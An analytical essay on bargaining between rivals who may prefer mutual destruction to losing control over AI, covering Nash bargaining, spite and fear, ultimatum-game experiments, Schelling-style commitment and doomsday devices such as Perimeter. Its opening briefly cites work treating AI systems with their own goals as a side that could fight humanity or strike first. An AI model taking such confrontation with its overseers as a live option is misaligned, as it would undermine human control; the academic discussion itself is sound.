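# Bargaining with actors who prefer mutual destruction to losing control over AI

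## When one side would rather destroy the prize than lose it

Control over AI is the power to decide how anyone builds, uses or stops the leading AI systems. States compete for it because their leaders expect it to bring military and economic supremacy. Companies compete for it with one another, as do founders, directors and investors within a single company. Officials compete for it too when they try to license, seize or shut down a system. AI systems may also become a party. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats AI systems with their own goals as a side that could fight humanity or strike a deal with it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game in which an AI system and the human authorities can each strike first. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability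 Asymmetry* that as long as AI remains a tool, the bargaining party is whoever controls it.

Rivals for control of AI usually have a reason to settle, because both would suffer if their fight destroyed what they want to control. The result could be a sabotaged data centre, a company that falls apart or, at the extreme, a war or a runaway AI system that ruins everybody. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how parties divide something they all want, mostly assumes that every party wants to avoid such outcomes. But some actors may prefer that everyone lose rather than a rival win, out of spite, principle or fear of the winner, or because they have bound themselves in advance.

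*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper by the researchers behind the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, describes something close to this. In the game, which simulates AI competition between states, teams playing a state that had fallen behind frequently started a conflict near the end to stop a rival from locking in its hegemony and values, undoing careful safety work. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players risk nothing. A team that starts a war may also simply expect to win it.

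### Four outcomes and one number

Suppose two actors, A and B, are competing for control over AI. For each actor, the contest can end in full control, control divided with the rival, total loss of control to the rival, or mutual destruction. A division could be a joint laboratory where both sides have votes, or a treaty that allows each side to run some kinds of system and not others. Each actor has its own scale, on which total loss is worth 0 and full control is worth 1. The destruction payoff, d, is the value of mutual destruction on that scale.

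| Outcome | Ordinary actor | Actor that prefers destruction to losing |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 1 | 1 |
| A share x of control | x | x |
| Total loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual destruction (d) | −4 | 0.3 |

Game theorists infer such numbers from an actor's choices among gambles. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so total loss can be set to 0 and full control to 1. If another scale gives W for full control, L for total loss and D for destruction, then d = (D − L) / (W − L). An actor whose d is 0.3 is indifferent between certain destruction and a gamble with a 30% chance of full control and a 70% chance of total loss. The ordinary actor, whose d is −4, is indifferent between total loss and a gamble with an 80% chance of full control and a 20% chance of destruction, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. Making defeat less bad for the loser raises L and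 so lowers d.

Several models of AI races assume ordinary or borderline actors. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race or pause, and the result is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe for everyone. The catastrophe can be worse than a win is good, and once it is bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that decisive defeat by a rival is exactly as bad as nuclear war, which puts d at 0, but concedes that this is probably unrealistic because states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs.

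Actors who would rather lose than cause a disaster can still risk one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control over AI weapons if they go ahead, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back. Holding back is worth 0.01 on the scale above. Suppose that going ahead gives them an even chance of victory if it doesn't end in disaster. With d at −4, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.05, so they go ahead even though they consider disaster far worse than defeat. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already found, using an early race model, that more enmity between competing teams can raise the danger of an AI disaster.

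### Which deals are possible

Let A's share of control be x, so that B gets 1 − x, and suppose that each values a share in proportion to its size: 0.4 of control is worth 0.4. Suppose too that failed talks end in destruction. A accepts any x at or above A's d. B accepts as long as 1 − x is at or above B's d, which means that x can go no higher than 1 minus B's d. Between those two limits lies the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to destruction. An actor with a negative d would take even nothing over destruction, so its minimum acceptable share is 0. A deal exists, then, when the two minimum acceptable shares add to at most 1. (If they add to exactly 1, a single division remains, and both sides are indifferent between it and destruction.)

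If A has a d of 0.3 and B has a d of 0.2, both would rather destroy everything than lose, but they can still agree on any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.8 of control.

*The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950), gives the standard answer to which of these divisions they will reach. Nash began with what each party gets if the two do not cooperate, now called the disagreement point, and asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers would agree on. They would not pass up a deal that was better for both. If their positions were symmetrical, they would gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen would not change their choice. Nor would changing the units in which each party's gains are measured, since those units are arbitrary. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal, called the Nash solution, that maximizes the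 product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

With destruction as the disagreement point, A gains x − 0.3 and B gains 0.8 − x. The product of these gains peaks at x = 0.55, midway between 0.3 and 0.8, so A gets 0.55 of control and B gets 0.45. Each ends up 0.25 better off than under destruction. In general, A's share is half of (1 + A's d − B's d), as long as that figure falls between 0 and 1. Each 0.1 increase in A's d therefore gives A another 0.05 of control. If A's d were 0, A would get only 0.4.

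An ordinary actor in A's position does far worse. If destruction is worth −4 to A instead of 0.3, the product is largest at x = 0, so B takes everything. A agrees because total loss is still four points better than destruction. Few real negotiations can be that lopsided, because the result requires that A have no doubt about what B will do and that the bargainers know each other's preferences exactly.

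The calculation above also assumes that destruction follows if talks fail. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, which rules out wrecking the prize. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargaining with threats. Two ordinary actors would both back away from destruction, so their disagreement point is more likely to be continued rivalry, and the calculation does not apply to them. An actor with a positive d who faces total loss would destroy the prize. The disagreement point can then be much worse for the other side than its position before the two met, a possibility that Mohseni stresses in applying Nash's solution to humans and AI. That side may therefore accept a peaceful bargain that leaves it worse off than no contact at all.

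Preferring destruction to defeat strengthens an actor's bargaining position. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the runner-up gets almost nothing and, unlike a nuclear power, has no second strike to deter the leader. But a runner-up who can destroy the prize, and would rather do so than lose, has something like a second strike. A leader who understands this has a strong reason to offer the runner-up a share of the prize.

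This bargaining strength has a limit. If A's d rises to 0.7 and B's to 0.5, A will accept no less than 0.7 of control and B no less than 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.2, but only 1 is available, so no division can satisfy both sides, however skilled their negotiators are.

### Why bargains fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that rational states should always have a peaceful settlement available that both prefer to war. In his example, two players can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each between $31 and $69. The minimum shares they would accept add up to $60, which is $100 minus the $40 they would spend on fighting. Because war always costs something, the minimum shares in Fearon's model always add up to less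 than the whole.

That reasoning fails at 0.7 and 0.5, where each actor values destruction above anything the other would concede and so doesn't see it as a waste. Fearon briefly allows for this exception when he calls war inefficient unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) discuss it for AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* They call a conflict costly when another outcome would have been better for everyone involved, and they warn that a conflict humans find costly might not be costly to the AI systems fighting it.

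Destruction can therefore result when the two sides' minimum acceptable shares are too high to satisfy together, and more information only makes the deadlock clearer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, interprets the approach of war in 1939 in a somewhat similar way. The more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Powell does not attribute this to a preference for destruction, so the case shows only that two sides can understand each other well and still find no acceptable terms.

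Even where a bargaining range exists, bargaining can fail for the reasons Fearon lists, the first of which is private information. Suppose that full control is worth 1 to B, destruction is worth 0.2 (d = 0.2), and B can make one final offer to A. A claims a d of 0.3, but B suspects that A is an ordinary actor who would accept an offer of zero. If B offers 0.3, A accepts and B keeps 0.7. If B offers zero, B gets full control if A is bluffing and destruction if A is not. Offering zero is better for B if the probability of a bluff is above 62.5%, so a rational B may accept up to a 37.5% risk of destruction even though a deal was available. If B were an ordinary actor with a d of −4, that probability would have to be above 94%. Whether B calls the bluff therefore depends as much on how bad destruction would be for B as on the evidence about A.

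Fearon also lists prizes that the parties cannot divide, though he doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Control over AI might be harder to split than territory if the first system to pull ahead decides everything. If d is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, an all-or-nothing prize leaves one side with 0, and that side prefers destruction. Powell objects that the parties could always draw lots. A draw that gives A a 55% chance of full control is worth 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B beforehand, the same as the Nash solution. But the loser then holds 0 and can still get 0.3 or 0.2 by wrecking everything. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are really a problem of keeping promises. An ordinary actor would grudgingly accept losing the draw, but one that prefers destruction to losing makes this problem as severe as it can be. If d is 0.7 for A and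 0.5 for B, a lottery does not help even beforehand, because their chances of winning would need to add up to at least 1.2 and can only add up to 1.

Deals that one side will break once its power has grown complete Fearon's list.

### Telling the preference from a bluff

An ordinary actor gains a lot if others believe it prefers destruction. If A's d really is 0.3, A also has a reason to exaggerate it. If B believes d is 0.6, the Nash solution gives A 0.7 of control instead of 0.55. But claiming 0.9 would be too much, because B would then see no possible deal.

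For that reason, B learns little from talk alone. If B made better offers to actors who announced a high d, every actor would announce one. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German leaders discounted it because Russia had good reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. Their own foreign secretary had predicted some bluster from St Petersburg a few days before.

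A signal carries information when a bluffer would not want to send it. States signal by mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties or staking their leaders' standing at home, and Fearon notes that the most convincing steps are often those that create a real risk of war. An observer can still misread the sign of d from such steps. The ordinary actor described above, facing certain loss, would accept up to a one-in-five chance of destruction to gain full control. A rival that runs a 10% risk may therefore have a d of −4 or of 0.3, and these values call for very different offers.

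## Spite, fear and principle as reasons to choose destruction

Actors with the same d can have different reasons for it, so an offer that would satisfy one may be useless to another. Suppose A has a d of 0.3 because it expects B to persecute it after winning. A credible promise of safety might then persuade A to accept a much smaller share of control. If A's d instead came from hatred of B, the promise would make no difference.

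### Four motives and three questions

Spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from a research group that studies conflict involving AI, gives as examples a general wish to thwart others, hostility towards a particular group, and vengefulness towards anyone who seems to have done wrong. In humans the general wish is rare, whereas the wish to punish wrongdoers is everywhere. (Training that rewards AI systems for beating one another might produce either.)

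Vengefulness needs to be considered separately, as a desire to punish unfairness, because it depends on how the rival has behaved. For example, a founder might wreck a company that a partner seized by fraud, but hand it over quietly after losing a fair vote.

A frightened actor may have no ill will toward its rival. It chooses destruction because it expects the winner to use control over AI to kill or oppress the loser.

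An actor with a principled objection believes it would be wrong for the rival, or for anyone, to control AI, regardless of how that would affect the actor's own safety. Such principles often rest on what psychologists and anthropologists call sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material goods. Fanatics will sacrifice almost anything for such a value, including their own followers.

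To help separate these motives, an analyst can ask whether the actor would still choose destruction if it were sure of its own safety, if a third party took control instead of the rival, or if nobody would ever find out who had done it.

| Motive | Sure of its own safety | Third party takes control | Nobody would ever know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Yes | Only if the spite extends to the third party | Yes |
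| Punishment of unfairness | Yes | Usually not, if the third party did nothing unfair | Less likely, if the aim is to teach a lesson |
| Fear of the winner | No | Only if the third party is also dangerous | Yes |
| Principle | Yes | Yes, if the principle rules out the third party too | Usually yes |

Actors often have more than one motive, and a leader in a crisis has good reason to lie about them, but conduct gives some evidence. An actor that keeps asking for safety guarantees is probably afraid. One that objects to a neutral custodian as strongly as to its rival is unlikely to be acting out of hatred for that rival, and one that plans to destroy the prize in secret can't be trying to make an example of anybody.

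### One formula for spite and fear

Suppose A values its own share of control, x, minus a times B's share, where a measures A's spite. A division is then worth x − a(1 − x) to A. Destruction leaves both sides with nothing, so it is worth 0. A accepts a division only if x − a(1 − x) is at least 0, which rearranges to

x ≥ a / (1 + a).

This minimum acceptable share is also A's d. Full control is worth 1 to A, total loss −a and destruction 0, so d = (0 + a) / (1 + a). If a is 0.25, d is 0.2. If d is 0.3, a is about 0.43, meaning A would give up 0.43 of a unit of control to deprive B of one unit. If a is 1, A insists on at least half.

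Two spiteful actors can still reach a deal if their minimum shares, a/(1 + a) and b/(1 + b), add up to at most 1, where b measures B's spite. Multiplying through by (1 + a)(1 + b) gives a + b + 2ab ≤ 1 + a + b + ab, which simplifies to ab ≤ 1. An actor with a = 3 demands three-quarters of control and can settle with any rival whose b is at most one-third. The deadlocked pair from the first section, with d at 0.7 and 0.5, would have a ≈ 2.33 and b = 1.

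Destruction usually costs an actor something beyond the prize, such as lives, money or a prison sentence. If that personal cost is k, destruction is worth −k to A instead of 0, and

d = (a − k) / (1 + a).

Now d is positive only when a exceeds k. The ordinary actor with a d of −4 fits this formula with no spite and a k of 4, and would need an a above 4 to prefer destruction to losing. An actor with an a of 1 and a k of 0.4 has a d of 0.3, the same as one with an a of 0.43 and no personal cost. A rival who knows d exactly therefore can't tell from d alone how spiteful the actor is.

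The formula covers only A's spite about B's share of control. A may also take satisfaction in whatever B suffers in the disaster, which would make the disaster a weaker deterrent. If each side loses 4 in the disaster, destruction is worth −4 + 4a to A, while total loss is worth −a. A then prefers destruction once a exceeds 0.8, instead of 4.

Fear leads to the same algebra as spite. Suppose A feels no spite but expects B to harm it in proportion to B's power, and would suffer a harm of h if it lost everything. A division is then worth x − h(1 − x) to A, so A's minimum share is h/(1 + h), or (h − k)/(1 + h) if destruction carries a personal cost k. If A is both spiteful and afraid, a + h replaces a. Even a rival who knows k can learn at most this sum, not a or h separately, from the offers A accepts and refuses.

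A guarantee of A's safety distinguishes fear from spite, because it lowers h but leaves a unchanged. In the deadlocked pair, if A's d of 0.7 comes entirely from fear, h is about 2.33, and a guarantee that removes 60% of the expected harm lowers it to 0.93. Since B's b is 1, the product falls below 1 and a deal becomes possible. If A's d comes from spite, the guarantee has no effect.

Reassurance also weakens A's bargaining position, so A has a reason to hide that it has been reassured. In the first section's example, where d was 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, A got 0.55 of control. If A's d comes entirely from fear, that share is worth about 0.36 to A after subtracting the harm it expects. A complete guarantee would reduce A's d to 0 and its share to 0.4, but A would no longer expect any harm, so it would be slightly better off. A would do better still if B kept believing A was afraid, because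 A would then get both the guarantee and the 0.55 share.

### What people destroy in experiments

Economists have measured how readily people pay to make someone else worse off. The best-known experiment is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the agreed share. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, so a refusal is mutual destruction on a small scale. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* reports that responders refuse offers of 20% or less more than half the time. If spite were their only motive, refusing 20% would imply that making the proposer lose a dollar was worth more than 25 cents to them.

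In another ultimatum experiment, *Money talks*, participants refused 47% of offers that gave them a fifth of the money but only 5% of even splits. They refused 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers. Many refusals were therefore a reaction to another person. Participants may have been punishing the person's unfairness or begrudging the person's gain. The comparison doesn't show which, because a computer neither intends to be unfair nor benefits from the money.

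Under the formula for spite, the size of the prize makes no difference, because a responder with a given value of a insists on the same percentage of any sum. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested this in Indian villages by varying the sum by a factor of 1,000. The game was designed to nudge proposers towards low offers, so that enough responders would face one. Responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when about a month's income was at stake, and one offer in 24 when the sum was about a year's income, according to the outline *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

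Slonim and Roth had earlier found a milder decline in Slovakia, where the stakes ranged from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) report in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* that players there refused 17.1% of offers at the lowest stakes and 8.8% at the highest, though the difference appeared only as players gained experience. Several other experiments in their survey found no effect, but most used much smaller sums than the Indian study. One explanation for the decline, which they draw from the economist Matthew Rabin, is that the satisfaction of punishing unfairness has an upper limit and the value of money does not. Someone who would pay at most $50 to punish an insulting offer refuses $5 out of $50 but accepts $5,000 out of $50,000. In the formula, *a* shrinks as the prize grows.

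Proposers in the ultimatum game do not seem to count on responders accepting a smaller share when the stakes are higher. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 studies and found that higher stakes had almost no effect on the percentage that proposers offered. Proposers may be more cautious when a refusal would cost them more.

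In the ultimatum game, a responder can destroy the proposer's share only by giving up their own. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, set a separate price for destruction. Their 116 participants, in groups of four, first won or lost money by betting. In each group, the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet had more to bet with and also received a gift, and everyone knew this. Each player could then "burn" other players' money at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound. Nobody could gain money by burning, but 62.5% of the players did it, and on average a player had almost half of their earnings burned by others.

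That price is k in the formula. Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a pound shows only that their a is above 0.25. The proportion of players who burned money hardly depended on the price, although they burned less at 25 pence.

Players who had received no gifts burned gift money much more readily than money won by betting. This looks like a protest against unfairness, even though the recipients hadn't made the rules. Players who had received gifts mainly burned betting winnings. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that these players expected the others to burn their money and were retaliating in advance.

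*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game, designed to rule out unfairness as a motive. Forty students in Tilburg earned money by rating magazine advertisements, with equal expected earnings for everyone. After each round they chose how much of an anonymous partner's money to destroy, up to 80 cents, at no cost or benefit to themselves. In an open version, the partner could see what they had done. In a hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was to blame. Players destroyed money in 8.5% of open decisions and 39.4% of hidden ones.

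Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that the players enjoyed being nasty, and that only fear of retaliation held them back when their partner could see what they did. They acknowledge that some may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same. Later work suggests that this expectation is important. Jeon and Mago (2026) review these experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* and report that, in a one-round version by Abbink and Herrmann, 56.3% of those who destroyed money in secret expected their partner to destroy theirs.

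A more direct test for fear is to take away the partner's ability to strike. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to "deactivate" their partner, wiping out the partner's accumulated earnings and any chance of retaliation. Nobody did this when only one player had the power, but when both had it, the destruction rate was 77.8%, mostly in the first round. In a simpler game, Simunovic and colleagues found rates of 4% when only one player could strike and about half when both could. Most of the people who had struck first chose a defence instead when the experimenters offered one.

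Jeon and Mago cite two other experiments in which 15.5% and about 11% of players destroyed a partner's money even though the partner could do nothing to them. A minority of people therefore seems to act out of pure spite, at least when it costs them little, but fear caused far more destruction in the first-strike games. Players in those games feared an attack during the contest, whereas the loser of a contest over AI may be more afraid of what the winner does afterwards. The two fears are fairly similar, though, because a deactivated player also ends up with nothing and cannot hit back.

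### Why spite alone rarely produces a deadlock

Two influential models turn such findings into formulas. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) assumes that people dislike inequality at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. If α measures how much someone minds being behind, a share x below one half is worth x − α(1 − 2x) to them. Setting this equal to 0, the value of destruction, gives a minimum acceptable share of α/(1 + 2α). This minimum is one-third when α is 1, and stays below one half however large α becomes.

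Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each person a coefficient between −1, for extreme spite, and 1, for extreme altruism. How much people value someone else's gains depends on their own coefficient and on what they believe the other person's to be. In an ultimatum game, a low offer suggests that the proposer is spiteful, which makes the responder more willing to refuse it.

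The results fit Levine's model better on some points. His spiteful players would have a reason to destroy money in the joy-of-destruction game, while Fehr and Schmidt's players would not, because doing so only puts them ahead of a partner who was, on average, their equal. Zizzo and Oswald also calculate that up to 86% of people could burn money under the mix of types that Levine estimated, more than the 62.5% who did. But neither model explains why the players without gifts cared so much about where the money had come from, or why a higher price for burning money didn't deter people.

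In both models the minimum acceptable share stays below one half, so two people who fit either model could always agree to split control evenly. A deadlock requires ab to exceed 1, which means at least one side cares more about the rival's share than about its own. Few people in laboratory experiments seem to care that much about a rival's share, since they rarely refuse an even split.

Fear has no such limit. Losing to a dangerous rival can harm an actor far more than winning would help it, so h can easily be 2 or 10. If no division satisfies both actors in a contest over AI, fear is a more likely cause than spite.

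### From students to states

Most of these experiments involved small sums. A country that destroyed a leading AI project, let alone started a war over one, would lose vastly more in proportion, and the Indian results suggest that people mostly stop refusing unfair offers when they would give up enough money by doing so. That is some reason to doubt that resentment alone would make a government choose destruction.

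But the person who decides may not be the one who suffers the harm. A leader who expects prison or execution after a defeat has little to lose by choosing destruction, even if k is enormous for the population. Also, participants who refuse an offer in an ultimatum game end up no poorer than they started, whereas a state or a founder who loses control over AI may lose a position they already hold. The experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when they face that kind of loss.

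States also decide through groups. In a series of large experiments, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found in *Nastiness in Groups* that people are more willing to harm others at their own cost when they decide in a group. Jeon and Mago put the rise at roughly 4% to 13% and attribute it to diffused responsibility. Destruction fell sharply when others could observe the decision or the group had to justify it through discussion. A cabinet that debates its options and keeps minutes might therefore be less destructive than a ruler's inner circle, whose members can blame one another.

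Hostility between real groups can also increase spite. In the experiments that Jeon and Mago review, Americans destroyed more of a stranger's income after learning the stranger's politics, and Indonesians who had lived through the Aceh conflict were more destructive towards people of another ethnicity. Dividing participants into arbitrary groups had no such effect. Rivalry between states is more like the ethnic and political cases, so experiments on anonymous students could understate spite between old enemies.

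The experiments could also overstate people's willingness to destroy. *What Drives Destruction?* (2020) found that destruction fell almost to zero when participants had something else to do, or when the thing they could destroy was described as joint property. Some participants in earlier experiments may have been destructive out of boredom. Because the rates depend so much on the setting, we can't use them to estimate how many leaders would wreck a data centre. The large effect of removing the threat is better evidence, because two separate teams found it using different games.

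### Sacred values and fanaticism

Principle fits the formula badly, because in the formula a large enough share of control always compensates an actor for what the rival gets. Someone who believes that nobody should control AI might prefer destruction even to full control. Their d would then be above 1, and no division could satisfy them.

Money may not make up the difference either, although it can in Fearon's account of bargaining between states. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required a painful concession, for example over land or the right of return. Some participants saw only the basic deal, some saw it with an added material benefit such as foreign aid, and others with a symbolic concession by the other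 side over one of its own sacred values. Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced them.

Political leaders gave similar answers when Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) interviewed them for *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution*. A senior Hamas leader refused to trade concessions for aid, but said an Israeli apology would be a beginning, though not enough. A rival who mistakes such a refusal for haggling and raises the offer may make matters worse.

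Other psychologists doubt that sacred values are as rigid as people make them sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people who had ruled out any trade-off often accepted one after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or improbable. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, argues that such trades outrage people, but that they often go along once someone redescribes the trade as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. This fits the finding about symbolic concessions and suggests that wording and sequence can matter more than the size of an offer. Participants in the peace-deal surveys were also reacting to imaginary proposals, so their answers had no consequences for them, whereas a negotiator who calls an issue sacred may be bluffing to get a better deal.

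A person can refuse to sell something without being willing to destroy it. People normally protect what they hold sacred, and someone who would never trade away a holy city is unlikely to want it in ruins. People prefer destruction only when a rival's possession of the thing seems a worse violation than its loss. They are probably more likely to make that judgement about an AI system than about a city, because few people revere the system and many could come to see a particular owner as intolerable.

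Fanaticism can push several terms of the formula in the same direction. Believers who expect a reward after death, or who count their own side's dead as martyrs, put k close to 0. If they see the rival as evil, a is high as well. Guarantees of personal safety do little to sway them because they care little about their own safety. Fanatics may also believe that God or history has already decided the contest in their favour. They will then overestimate their chance of winning outright and turn down generous offers, even if they would not choose destruction once they knew they had lost.

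## Commitment: binding oneself to carry out a ruinous threat

An actor that feels neither spite nor fear can still make a believable threat of destruction if it first gives up its ability to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and made it central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of it as a graduate student and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

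The game of Chicken shows how commitment works. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Suppose A and B are ordinary actors with a d of −4, and each can hold out for full control over AI or give way. If both give way, they split control evenly.

| | B gives way | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0, B 1 |
| A holds out | A 1, B 0 | A −4, B −4 |

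A and B each want to hold out if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will hold out, so neither can decide what to do just by reasoning about the other. The game has an equilibrium in which each holds out one time in nine. Each then gets about 0.44 on average, and they destroy the prize about once in 81 games. But if A visibly makes itself unable to give way, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, B gets 0 by giving way and −4 by holding out, so B gives way and A gets the whole prize.

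Commitment also works when the parties can divide control in any proportion. In the first section, an ordinary A got nothing from a B with a d of 0.2. Suppose A can bind itself to destroy the prize unless it gets 0.79 of control. B must then choose between 0.21 of control and destruction, which is worth 0.2 to B, so B accepts. A dislikes destruction as much as before, but its minimum acceptable share has risen from 0 to 0.79. A could not have won 0.85 this way, because B would have chosen destruction over 0.15. The most that A can gain by committing itself is 1 minus B's d, which is 0.8 here.

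Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone making a threat says they will do something they would rather not do when the time comes, whereas someone giving a warning says what they would want to do anyway. An actor with a d of 0.3 that promises to wreck everything if it loses is giving a warning and only has to prove it is sincere. An ordinary actor that says the same is making a threat. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion won't believe the threat unless the man has somehow left himself no choice.

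The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the person making it. Schelling disagreed. Once B believes that A is bound, B compares its own outcomes from conceding and from destruction. A's losses don't affect B's choice, whether A's d is −4 or −400.

### What a commitment needs

Schelling illustrates the requirements with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

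The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it, because he will keep holding out for more. It also fails if the buyer can get out of it. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The bet comes too late if the seller has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000. A commitment therefore has to be visible, irreversible and made before the rival commits.

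Few real commitments are as firm as that bet. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less, and governments that negotiate under a law the legislature can't change in time. A state that wanted to bind itself in a contest over AI could give officers standing orders to wreck its data centres if a rival took them over. This would bind the state only if the rival believed that nobody could countermand the orders, and governments usually can.

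### Doomsday machines

In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device that would leave no doubt that a ruinous threat would be carried out. In his description, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the device could destroy all human life. It would be connected to a computer and to sensors all over the United States, and perhaps buried thousands of feet underground. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set the device off. Kahn guessed that it might cost $10 billion.

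Kahn did not want anyone to build the machine. A paper from the Hudson Institute lists the six qualities he looked for in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine is not controllable, because deterrence can break down and the machine would then kill everybody without giving any human a chance to intervene. Kahn thought most decision-makers would sooner appease an enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a machine. Their reluctance makes sense for ordinary actors, who gain from the machine only while it stays unused and suffer the full −4 if a rival miscalculates or a sensor fails.

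The Soviet Union came closest to building something of the kind with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system designed to launch nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio bunker near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The bunker could then operate without further instructions, with a small crew to carry out some mechanical steps. If its instruments detected both a loss of contact with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would compose a launch order and send it to special command rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order directly to the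 missiles. In a test on 13 November 1984, a rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the trigger was ever automatic. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises what they told a Pentagon contractor. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several others said that the military had deployed the trigger but would activate it only in a crisis. In the contractor's record of the interviews, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensors, but that Marshal Akhromeyev rejected the design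 and the trigger "was never realized".

Even in Blair's account, people have to switch the system on. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) likewise describes a launch procedure that requires an advance command and confirmed nuclear detonations on Russian territory. Perimeter was a weaker commitment than Kahn's machine because Soviet leaders could decide not to activate it.

Perimeter was also secret, and a device can deter only rivals who know about it. When Blair published his account, nine years after the test, other specialists thought it unlikely though not impossible, The Independent reported. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's idea, the Soviet leader makes the same mistake. He installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone, and a rogue American commander triggers it, as Daniel Ellsberg recounts in a book excerpt published by WTTW.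 A comment on Perimeter from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), takes its title from the film.

In the bargaining model, a secret commitment only adds danger. If A secretly binds itself to demand 0.79, B still takes A for an ordinary actor that would accept an offer of nothing. B therefore offers nothing, and the result is mutual destruction.

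The secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Two Russian sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say that its designers intended this, in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who is sure that the country can retaliate has less reason to launch at the first sign of an attack, which may be a false alarm. The system reassures leaders in this way whether or not the enemy knows about it.

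### Pretending to be stubborn

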